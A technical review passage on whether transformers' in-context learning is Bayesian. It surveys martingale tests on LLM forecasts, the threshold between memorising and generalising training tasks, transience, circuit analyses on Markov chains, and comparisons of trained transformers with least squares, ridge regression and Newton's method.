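Falck and colleagues used three kinds of data:

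- **Bernoulli data.** Tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, written as ones and zeros.
- **Gaussian data.** Numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- **Clinical text.** Records that state whether each patient has a fever and a particular disease. The disease affects 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the others.

The prompts stated that the examples were independent and came from the same distribution. The models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4.

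Each model sampled many continuations of the sequence, or paths, with 200 per test for the numerical data. One statistic compared the averages of a path's first and second halves to detect drift. Another measured whether an example's relation to later ones stayed the same as the gap between them grew. A model failed if a statistic fell outside the range that a reference Bayesian model produced in the same procedure.

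| Data | Length of sampled path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Half the observed data | Most models pass, but GPT-4 fails for two of the three coins |
| Bernoulli | Twice the observed data | Failures are much more common |
| Gaussian, mean −1 | Half the observed data | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly fail |
| Gaussian, mean 0 | Half the observed data | Models often pass |
| Clinical text | Half the observed data | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviate |

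Results for a mean of 1 were similar to those for −1. The smallest GPT-3 model did badly even on short Bernoulli paths. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated ten times as many tosses as their prompts contained, their forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

GPT-3.5's apparent success on the Gaussian data is misleading. A Bayesian who knows the numbers have a variance of 1 must predict a variance slightly above 1, because the mean is uncertain. GPT-3.5's samples had a variance of only 0.71.

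Falck and colleagues also tested how quickly each model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as it saw more tosses. In a standard Bayesian model, quadrupling the data roughly halves the spread of plausible values. They estimated each language model's spread from the variation between its sampled paths. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

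GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tuned to follow instructions, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning may make models less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-3 model on similar data improved its results, but the model still didn't pass every test.

### What the failures rule out

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but this is too broad. They have good evidence that it isn't Bayesian inference that treats the examples as exchangeable, but Bayesian inference doesn't require exchangeability. For example, someone who thinks a coin is wearing down in a way that favours heads should give toss 100 a higher chance of heads than toss 51. This forecast is coherent, but it fails the martingale test.

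Order often matters in ordinary text, so the predictions that minimise log loss on it may well depend on order. Falck and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian model in Xie and colleagues' theory is not exchangeable. That model tracks the unnatural breaks between demonstrations, although under the theory's assumptions it behaves much like one that treats the demonstrations as independent.

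This defence is weaker than it looks, because the prompts stated that the examples were independent and identically distributed, and a Bayesian who believed that would have treated them as exchangeable. Appealing to an unspecified belief about order also brings back the problem that any model is Bayesian about its own joint distribution. To explain the results, a defender would have to specify the model's beliefs about order and predict the direction of the drift.

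An odd prior doesn't fully explain GPT-3.5's uncertainty either. Its confidence after a few tosses would require a strong prior close to the truth, but such a prior would also make it confident after many tosses, when its uncertainty was too large.

Falck and colleagues note that a model might follow the Bayesian rule at most steps but occasionally depart from it. Longer sampled paths are more likely to include such a departure: with a 1% chance at each step, 22% of 25-step paths would contain one, compared with 63% of 100-step paths. Falck and colleagues removed outlying paths to reduce this problem. Still, drift over a long path of a model's own output is weak evidence about how it answers a single query after real demonstrations, which is how people usually use in-context learning. The failures on short Gaussian paths are harder to dismiss, although each Gaussian number takes several tokens,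 which makes the task harder than predicting ones and zeros.

### Averaging over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact exchangeable Bayesians, and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They measure the cost as extra log loss relative to a Bayesian forecast $b$. If $q^g$ is the model's forecast when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar{q}$ is its average over orders, then

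$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The last term, $J$, measures how much worse it is to use one arbitrary order than to average over orders. It is zero if the order makes no difference.

This identity holds for any model, so it can't show that the averaged forecast is Bayesian. Averaging doesn't guarantee the martingale property either. For example, after 7 heads and 3 tails, a forecaster who bets in proportion to the squares of the counts gives heads a 49/58 chance, or 84.5%, regardless of order. Averaging over the next imagined toss raises that to 85.8%. Falck and colleagues had also shuffled the observed examples for each sampled path, so the failures they found remain after one kind of averaging.

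After 256 coin tosses, recording a toss using the forecasts of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters took 0.020 and 0.011 bits more than using the Bayesian forecast. (These figures are for forecasts mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast, to avoid probabilities near zero.) This is a small loss, since a fair coin takes one bit per toss. But after 256 tosses almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer, so Chlon and colleagues also looked at short sequences. After four heads in four tosses, the raw frequency gives heads a probability of 100%, while Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives 83%. With four tosses, the Qwen models' forecasts, averaged over orderings of the tosses, were clearly closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies.

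A model's prediction can be closer to the Bayesian forecast than to a cruder one without being close to it. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model saw four noisy points from a line, written as digits, and had to predict the next digit. Its prediction was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 1.43 bits from a least-squares forecast that ignored uncertainty about the line. With 100 points, the distance from the Bayesian forecast fell to 0.13 bits.

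Much of the effect of order came from position information. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers within each demonstration, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21 in the 7-billion-parameter model, though its predictions became slightly worse. The effect of order also depends on the task. Averaging over orders reduced Qwen's loss by about 0.002 nats per question on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but by about 0.10 nats per token when it answered questions from several pieces of evidence. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Llama 3.1's loss on the evidence task fell by only about 0.01 nats per token.

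Chlon and colleagues also intervened on Qwen's internal states by copying a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different numbers of ones and zeros. This restored about 88% of the difference between the model's predictions, while copying random directions had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use an internal summary of the counts, which the sampled paths could not show. A Bayesian calculation needs such a summary, but so does a method that just reports the observed frequency.

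### A test with repeated questions

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They asked for many answers in a row to the same question, so that each new answer depended on the earlier ones. Because there were only a few options, they could read the exact probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

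On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama's average forecast drifted during roughly the first five answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this drift to a warm-up period and describe the settled forecast as the model's true belief. They reduced the drift by first adding a few answers the model had given independently, and reduced it further by fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

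But a stable forecast isn't necessarily a better one. Llama scored 78% on CommonsenseQA when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the long-run average of its repeated answers. Starting the process with five independent answers brought the score back to 78%. Without them, the average differed so much from the model's direct answers that it is hard to regard it as the belief the model had all along. Kim and colleagues stress that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and that reducing the drift did not always make the model's probabilities more accurate.

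## Memorised tasks, new tasks and the prior a model uses

Two priors could describe a transformer trained on a finite list of tasks. The first gives equal probability to every task on the list and none to any other. The second is the wider distribution from which the researchers drew the list. The log-loss argument supports the first, because every training prompt comes from a listed task. A model with that prior would treat each new task as one of the listed tasks or a blend of them, but trained transformers often handle new tasks well.

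### Two forecasts for linear regression

For linear regression, both forecasts have exact formulas. Let the training tasks be $T$ coefficient vectors $w_1, \dots, w_T$ from a standard normal distribution, and let the labels have normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The memorising predictor estimates the coefficients as

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_t^\top x_i)^2\right)}{\sum_s \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_s^\top x_i)^2\right)}$$

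The memorising predictor averages the training tasks, giving the most weight to those that fit the demonstrations best. The generalising predictor is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the only training tasks have slopes of 0.5 and 3, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt is 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →. The memorising predictor gives the slope of 3 96% of the weight and predicts 8.7, while the generalising predictor predicts 5. With more demonstrations of doubling, the generalising predictor approaches the right answer, 6, but the memorising predictor approaches 9, because 3 is the training slope closest to 2.

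With enough training tasks, almost any new task is close to one of them, so the two predictors give nearly the same output. Researchers can distinguish the predictors experimentally only when there are fewer training tasks.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to about a million tasks. Each task had eight input variables, and each prompt had up to 16 demonstrations. The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts. Every prompt had new inputs and noise, but its coefficients always came from the list.

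When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer did as well as the memorising predictor on those tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression far sooner than the memorising predictor's did. It therefore did better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, even though it was trained only to do well on those. With 32,768 training tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor still did badly.

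More training on the same list of tasks increased memorising when the list had up to 16,384 tasks. With 32,768 or more, larger training batches and doubling the number of steps each brought the transformer closer to ridge regression instead. Raventós and colleagues conclude that there is a threshold between these two numbers, and that with unlimited data the change from memorising to ridge regression would be abrupt. The threshold was roughly proportional to the number of input variables, at about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for 8, 16 and 32 variables. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

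They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it differs from the Bayesian forecast for the training distribution. The result is evidence against any theory in which the model's prior is the list of training tasks. But ridge regression is also a Bayesian forecast, with a different prior, so whether the behaviour counts as Bayesian depends on the prior assumed.

The transformer still did better than the memorising predictor when the researchers blurred each of the predictor's tasks into a small normal distribution, with the width that worked best on new tasks. This counts against the simpler explanation that the transformer can't store so many tasks precisely.

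Another possibility is that the models needed more training. The researchers trained a smaller model, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for two million steps. For most of the shorter task lists, its predictions approached ridge regression and then moved away. Each doubling of the list delayed this turning point by a factor of about 1.4. With more than 1,024 tasks, no turning point appeared, although this pattern implied that one should have. A finite run can't rule out a much later turn.

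### In-context learning that fades

The rise and fall on shorter lists is an example of transience, in which a model becomes able to learn from the prompt and then loses that ability with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied transience in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight labelled images and a query image. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from a matching image in the prompt or remember it.

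To measure copying, the researchers gave two characters the labels 0 and 1 at random in each test prompt. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. The decline is surprising because copying was enough to solve every training prompt. It also occurred in deeper models. More characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

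In this experiment, a model that memorises each character's label can ignore the demonstrations, whereas the memorising predictor for regression still needs them to identify the task.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a Bayesian explanation of both the threshold and transience. They trained transformers on linear regression, on classification, and on predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. In each case, the outputs were usually close to those of the memorising or generalising predictor, and in between during the transition. They therefore model the transformer's forecast as a mixture:

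$$p = s\,p_{\text{mem}} + (1 - s)\,p_{\text{gen}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta_{\text{loss}} - \Delta_{\text{complexity}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ is the memorising predictor's advantage on the training tasks, and $\Delta_{\text{complexity}}$ is how much more complex that predictor is. To estimate $\Delta_{\text{complexity}}$, the researchers compress the code and data that each predictor needs, raise the two file sizes to a power $\beta$, and take the difference. The memorising predictor stores every training task, so its file grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's outputs.

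The formula treats training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, with a prior that favours simple ones. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. Later the loss term takes over and the model memorises. The crossover comes at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{complexity}}}{\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{loss}}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the loss advantage quadruples the crossover time. A longer list of tasks increases the complexity gap and reduces the loss advantage, so the crossover time grows faster than the list. If the list is long enough, the model may not memorise it in any practical amount of training.

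The formula fits very well. Across 72 combinations of task and model settings, with 11 training runs and three fitted numbers per combination, the average $R^2$ for regression was 0.97. The formula also predicted runs not used to fit it. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted complexity penalty fell accordingly.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. On their account, a learner that prefers simple predictors can rationally start with ridge regression despite its higher training loss.

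They also dispute the claim that models above the threshold only move towards ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer's predictions got closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising predictor faster. This is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues measured, since the distance from ridge regression did shrink, but it weakens the inference that such models would never memorise.

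The good fit is evidence only that the account matches the network's behaviour, because the account doesn't cover the network's weights. In three classification settings, the complexity measure also failed to capture the transformer's preference for memorising short lists, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. With a constant learning rate, transformers did not reach the full memorisation that the formula predicts.

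### Memorising one degree at a time

Turnbull and Simon derive transience from kernel ridge regression on whole prompts, without fitting anything to a training run. Their model has no attention and no learned features.

The method's target is the memorising predictor, because that is the average correct answer for any given prompt in the training distribution. The theory of kernel regression splits a target into eigenfunctions, which are patterns that the kernel learns separately. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is learned to the extent

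$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ falls as the number of training prompts grows. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore come first.

For a kernel that depends only on the lengths of the prompt vectors and the angles between them, such as the Gaussian kernel, the patterns are approximately polynomials in the prompt's entries. Low-degree polynomials have the largest eigenvalues, provided that the coefficients in the kernel's own expansion fall quickly. By symmetry, the memorising predictor contains only odd degrees:

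| Degree | Main term | Property of the training tasks | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average training task applied to the query | Mean | Same coefficients for every prompt |
| 3 | $\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_*$ | Covariance | Approximates the generalising predictor |
| 5 | Products of two labels | Skewness | Begins to favour the training tasks |
| 7 | Products of three labels | Kurtosis (weight of the tails) | Favours them more |

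The properties in the third column are cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's shape. In a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the covariance are zero. In a finite sample from it, they take small nonzero values by chance, which shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Only the memorising predictor uses these chance values. That is why the generalising predictor is approximately the memorising predictor cut off after degree three, and why a longer list of tasks delays memorising.

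The degree-three term is the same sum that linear attention computes. If the training tasks have a mean of zero and the inputs have variance $1/d$, the kernel's prediction at this stage is

$$\hat{y}_* \approx \frac{d}{n + d + 1}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i^\top x_*$$

for $n$ demonstrations of $d$ variables. Apart from the scale of the inputs, this is the best single step of gradient descent for noiseless data. On average it recovers a fraction $n/(n + d + 1)$ of the true coefficients.

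Turnbull and Simon's main example has five input variables, seven demonstrations per prompt and 16 training tasks. They ran the kernel method on up to 50,000 prompts and found that its errors on both old and new tasks closely followed the theory. As the number of prompts grew, the method first predicted from the mean task and then came close to ridge regression. The predicted rise in error on new tasks comes beyond 50,000 prompts, on theoretical curves that extend to $10^{12}$, so they predicted memorising in this example but did not observe it.

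The researchers made the example easier in two ways. They transformed the inputs in each prompt so that $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ was always the same multiple of the identity, which makes ridge regression exactly proportional to the degree-three term. Without this step, the fraction $n/(n + d + 1)$ would be 7/13, or 54%. They also designed a kernel that is linear in the query and leaves out the even degrees, which the target doesn't need. Separate checks showed that the eigenfunctions of several standard kernels also follow the theory, but those kernels need far more prompts to learn the task.

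To observe memorising, Turnbull and Simon trained networks with a frozen random first layer, which behave much like kernel methods but can process more data. On a smaller problem with eight tasks, the error on new tasks fell as the network learned the degree-three term, then rose after about ten million prompts as it learned the degree-five term.

In another experiment they used just four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their mean was zero and their covariance was the identity. The network generalised almost perfectly and hadn't memorised the tasks after about 800 million prompts. At least for this kind of network, the number of tasks therefore matters mainly because it affects their statistics.

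The theory also gave a prediction about transformers, which do learn features. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer models on three lists of 256 tasks, all with zero mean and identity covariance. The first list was an ordinary sample from a normal distribution. The other two paired each task with its negative, which removes skewness and every other odd cumulant. One of the paired lists kept 30% of its original kurtosis, and the other had almost none.

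All the models first approached ridge regression. The model with the ordinary list began to memorise first, the one with reduced kurtosis began later, and the one with almost no kurtosis kept generalising for all 300,000 steps. The comparison between the two symmetric lists is the best controlled, because the ordinary list also differs from them in skewness. All three lists had the same length, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference.

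This relation between low degree and generalisation depends on the task distribution. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers can also learn the best predictor for tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. Because the Laplace distribution's kurtosis isn't zero, the generalising predictor itself needs higher-degree terms. Removing kurtosis from the training tasks would therefore remove information that this predictor uses.

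The kernel results prove that a model with fixed features can learn this task in context and later lose the ability. They don't show that transformers keep their features fixed. The transformer experiment tests only whether the network learns simple statistics before complicated ones, and a network that learns features could do that too. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

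We can conclude little about language models from these results. The theory covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs and prompts of a fixed length, and Turnbull and Simon only conjecture that, in other settings, generalising solutions are low-degree parts of memorising ones. Also, no one can compute the cumulants of the tasks in a text corpus because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide the text into tasks.

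Eigenvalues also explain ordinary overfitting in a single layer of linear attention. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved the layer's training exactly for a fixed set of prompts, each from a different task. With ten input variables, a layer trained on 10 prompts fitted them almost perfectly while its error on new prompts rose, because it was memorising individual prompts rather than tasks. With 100 prompts, the error on new prompts fell throughout training. Turnbull and Simon note that linear attention can't express the memorising predictor, so it can't reproduce the shift from generalising to memorising a list of tasks.

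### Four phases on Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the network's internals to find what produces each behaviour. Their tasks are Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence from one of the training chains and predicts the next state.

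The model can use the frequency of each state or the frequency of each transition. In the sequence A B A B A, state A is the most common, but B has followed A every time, so the two statistics suggest different continuations. The model can also use either statistic to estimate probabilities directly from the sequence, which works for new chains, or to identify which training chain produced it. These choices give four strategies, and training moves between them in an order that depends on the number of chains:

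| Training chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Generalises from state frequencies, memorises using state frequencies, then memorises using transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises from state frequencies, generalises from transitions, then memorises using transitions |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalises from state frequencies, then from transitions, and apparently stays there |

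To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph of connections between its attention layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and output. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each strategy.

The circuit that generalises from transitions is an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer records at each position the state before it. The second layer attends to positions whose recorded state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is A, this gives the frequencies of the states that have followed A.

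In the memorising circuit, by contrast, the first attention layer and MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a single "task vector". The second MLP combines this vector with the current state to produce the transition probabilities of a stored chain.

When the researchers copied the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the model predicted with the first chain's transition table. This interchange intervention is much stronger evidence of an algorithmic match than similar outputs are. Simple decoders also recovered the training chains' posterior probabilities from the vector better than they recovered the transition frequencies. In this phase, then, the network seems to carry out the central step of the Bayesian calculation, which is to infer the task before predicting.

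The lower threshold is about 94 chains. Below it, the transformer memorises the chains before an induction head can form. Adding chains slows memorisation, but the induction head still takes about the same time to form. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's learning, which roughly doubled the threshold. They also sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the chain's identity, which raised the threshold about tenfold. Near the threshold, training runs that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or didn't form one within 50,000 steps.

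**The upper threshold** seems to be a limit on capacity. In the middle range, the time before memorising takes over grows roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains would make it about four times as long. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from this curve, and a second method gives about 5,000. Nobody has directly observed a model that would generalise forever. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the threshold by a factor of ten, which suggests that the main bottleneck is turning a task vector into the right transition table.

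### One function or two circuits

In the spectral explanation, the model learns a single function in stages, generalising partway through and memorising by the end. In the circuit explanation, separate mechanisms for generalising and memorising compete during training. Singh and colleagues had already reported preliminary evidence of this kind of competition.

The kernel results show that transience doesn't require competing circuits, since a model with fixed features can't form circuits, but they don't rule out competition in transformers. Kernel ridge regression has only one solution for a given data set, so it can't explain why some of Gibson and colleagues' runs formed an induction head and others memorised when the training data was identical. It also can't explain why slowing one part of a network moves the threshold. The circuit account doesn't obviously explain why a list of 256 tasks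 should be harder to memorise when its kurtosis is zero.

One of Gibson and colleagues' experiments suggests that the two explanations overlap. They forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. Training still went through the same four phases if the model's vectors had about 100 entries, enough for all the transition probabilities. The task-vector circuit can therefore generalise when there are many chains and memorise when there are few, without a competing induction head.

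The explanations disagree about very long training. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, a kernel method with unlimited data always eventually memorises a finite list of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies the same for transformers whenever memorising has a lower loss, although this may take impossibly long. Gibson and colleagues expect a network of fixed size to generalise indefinitely once the list exceeds its capacity. Raventós and colleagues also expect lasting generalisation above their threshold. However, making their smaller model deeper or wider raised that threshold, while making the main model wider did not, so capacity may be only part of the reason.

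## Tests of exact simulation on least squares

Transformers trained on enough different linear tasks make predictions close to those of ridge regression, or of least squares when the labels contain no noise. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on noiseless problems with 20 variables and scaled the squared error so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of about 1. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 demonstrations. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 at 40. It can't have relied on memorised tasks, because even the best match among the 32 million linear functions it saw in training would have had an error of about 0.2.

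When there are fewer demonstrations than variables, many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and the standard version of least squares picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The transformer's predictions also followed that function. When Garg and colleagues added label noise, which was absent from training, the transformer's error peaked near 20 demonstrations, as the error of least squares does.

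In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2023), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues found that the best-matching formula depends on the noise and on the size of the network. They used problems with eight variables. On noiseless data, a 16-layer model agreed closely with least squares, and much less well with nearest neighbours or one step of gradient descent. On noisy data, it agreed best with ridge regression. Of the five penalties they compared, the best-fitting one was always the Bayesian value, which is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. When that ratio was 1/4, the model's average squared difference from ridge regression with that penalty was 0.000033, compared with 0.0015 from least squares.

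Akyürek and colleagues found that, on noiseless data, the algorithm a model most resembled depended on its depth. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was loose. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers came closest to least squares. They describe these changes as transitions between algorithms. A single iterative method could produce the same sequence if deeper models ran more of its steps, because stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

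### What probes recover

These results show a functional match on familiar prompts. To look for the steps behind it, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover the vector $X^\top y$ and the least-squares coefficients from the hidden layers of a model for four-variable problems. In a one-variable example with demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, these are 10 and 2. Gradient descent and the direct formula both need $X^\top y$ to calculate the coefficients, so one would expect it to appear in earlier layers. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ by about layer 7 and the coefficients by about layer 12.

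The probes could not recover either quantity accurately from the input layer, so they were not solving the regression themselves. They also recovered $X^\top y$ less accurately from a control network that was trained on one fixed linear function and so did not need to learn from the demonstrations.

This evidence can't identify the algorithm, though. Any network that answers arbitrary queries correctly must hold the equivalent of the coefficients, whatever algorithm it used to find them. The other target, $X^\top y$, is proportional to the first gradient step from zero, but it also appears in the formulas for least squares and ridge regression. The most successful probes were small neural networks rather than linear maps, so the probes may have done part of the calculation. Akyürek and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They did not overwrite the decoded coefficients to see whether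 the predictions changed to match.

### Newton's method and the speed of convergence

Algorithms that reach the same answer can approach it at very different speeds. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this to compare gradient descent with iterative Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

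$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat{w}_k = M_k X^\top y$$

In the small example, $S$ is 5 and $X^\top y$ is 10. If $M$ starts at 0.1 and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1, the predictions at the query 3 are as follows.

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| Fifth | 5.8125 | 5.9999 |

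Each gradient step halves the relative error, while each Newton update squares it. Newton's fifth estimate equals gradient descent's sixteenth. Newton's advantage is greater on ill-conditioned problems, in which the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $S$ to the smallest is high. The number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to this ratio, but the number of Newton steps grows only with its logarithm.

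Fu and colleagues used the same GPT-2 architecture as Garg and colleagues. They trained a separate linear readout for each layer to get its prediction, then looked for the number of Newton or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to that layer's. Each middle layer advanced the solution by about three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Ill-conditioned data hardly slowed the transformer down.

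This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because other fast methods would produce similar results. Fu and colleagues note that a variant of gradient descent can reach Newton-like speed by approximating the inverse implicitly, and GD++ works in a related way. The separate readouts also show only what someone could decode at each layer, so the network itself may not keep a running estimate.

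The known constructions don't describe the trained network either. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k$ layers plus a fixed number of extra layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear attention can carry out one Newton iteration for inverting a matrix in two layers. Neither result explains how a single layer could make as much progress as three iterations.

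### A floor on precision

An iterative algorithm keeps improving until it reaches the limits of computer arithmetic, which for 32-bit numbers is a squared error of roughly $10^{-14}$. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers do the same. Each problem had 20 noiseless demonstrations and five variables, and the transformer had to output the five coefficients.

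At first, adding layers improved precision faster than adding gradient steps would, much as Fu and colleagues had found. The gains then stopped, and networks with 32 and 64 layers had almost the same squared error. The best network reached an error of about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent run to convergence is almost a million times more precise.

Fixed depth would explain slow progress but not a halt, even though it limits the network to finitely many steps while gradient descent in this comparison could run as many as necessary. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ is 25 times the smallest. With the best fixed step size, going from 32 gradient steps to 64 would still cut the slowest-shrinking part of the squared error by a factor of about 170. Newton's method would reach the limit of 32-bit arithmetic in only about eight iterations. So neither method should stall between 32 and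 64 layers if each layer runs at least one accurate step.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which both algorithms need. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers between positions, or to take fixed weighted sums of them, with a squared error of about $10^{-8}$. Even eight-layer transformers only reached an error of $10^{-6}$ when multiplying pairs of numbers.

They also proved that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly for all possible inputs. The head outputs an average of value vectors, each a linear function of a token, so no entry of the output can exceed the largest matching entry among those vectors. Making every token ten times as large raises this limit tenfold but the squares a hundredfold, so the squares exceed the limit when the inputs are large enough. The theorem does not address how closely a deep network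 with multilayer perceptrons can approximate multiplication over a limited range.

### Multiplying the labels by ten

Changing the scale of the labels is a sharper test than checking precision. The least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so multiplying all the labels by ten must multiply the prediction by ten. For example, a method that predicts 6 for "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" must predict 60 for "1 → 20, 2 → 40, 3 →". Because the inputs stay the same, so do the matrix to invert, the safe step size and the number of steps needed. Gradient descent from zero, Newton's method, ridge regression with a fixed penalty and kernel smoothers whose weights depend only on the inputs all scale this way. Apart from rounding, the squared error of any such method becomes exactly 100 times as large.

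When Liu and colleagues made the targets ten times larger, the squared error of a trained 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of $10^8$, a million times more than any of these methods allows. Scaling the targets doesn't change the difficulty of the problem, so neither too few steps nor an ill-conditioned matrix can explain the failure. The transformer's answers may still have been roughly right, because a rise of $10^8$ from a level near $10^{-8}$ would bring the squared error to about 1, when the average squared coefficient is 100.

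Garg and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this failure. Tripling the coefficients should multiply the squared error by nine, from 0.0006 to about 0.005, but their model's error rose to 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58.

### Unfamiliar directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on 20-variable problems whose inputs all came from the same 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new prompts from that subspace and badly on prompts from the other ten directions, whereas least squares treats all directions alike. Its error rose gradually as they mixed in more of the unfamiliar directions. Least squares restricted to the familiar directions made different errors, so the transformer wasn't simply ignoring the unfamiliar ones.

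The opposite change does little harm. Garg and colleagues trained a model on inputs spanning all 20 dimensions, then drew each test prompt's inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. The error after 20 demonstrations was 0.0014.

Part of Hill and colleagues' result may have little to do with the algorithm. If training inputs never vary in some direction, the weights applied to that direction get almost no training and stay close to their random starting values. Later layers then receive a distorted input, and even a perfect solver would fail.

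Hill and colleagues found a similar failure when they restricted the coefficients to a subspace instead of the inputs. The network had seen every input direction, so garbled inputs can't be the cause. But a Bayesian forecaster would fail too, because a prior based on the training tasks gives no probability to coefficients outside the subspace. On the training tasks, this forecaster needs only 10 demonstrations to find the coefficients, while ordinary least squares needs 20. Training therefore rewards the network for departing from least squares, and the failure is evidence against that algorithm but consistent with the Bayesian account.

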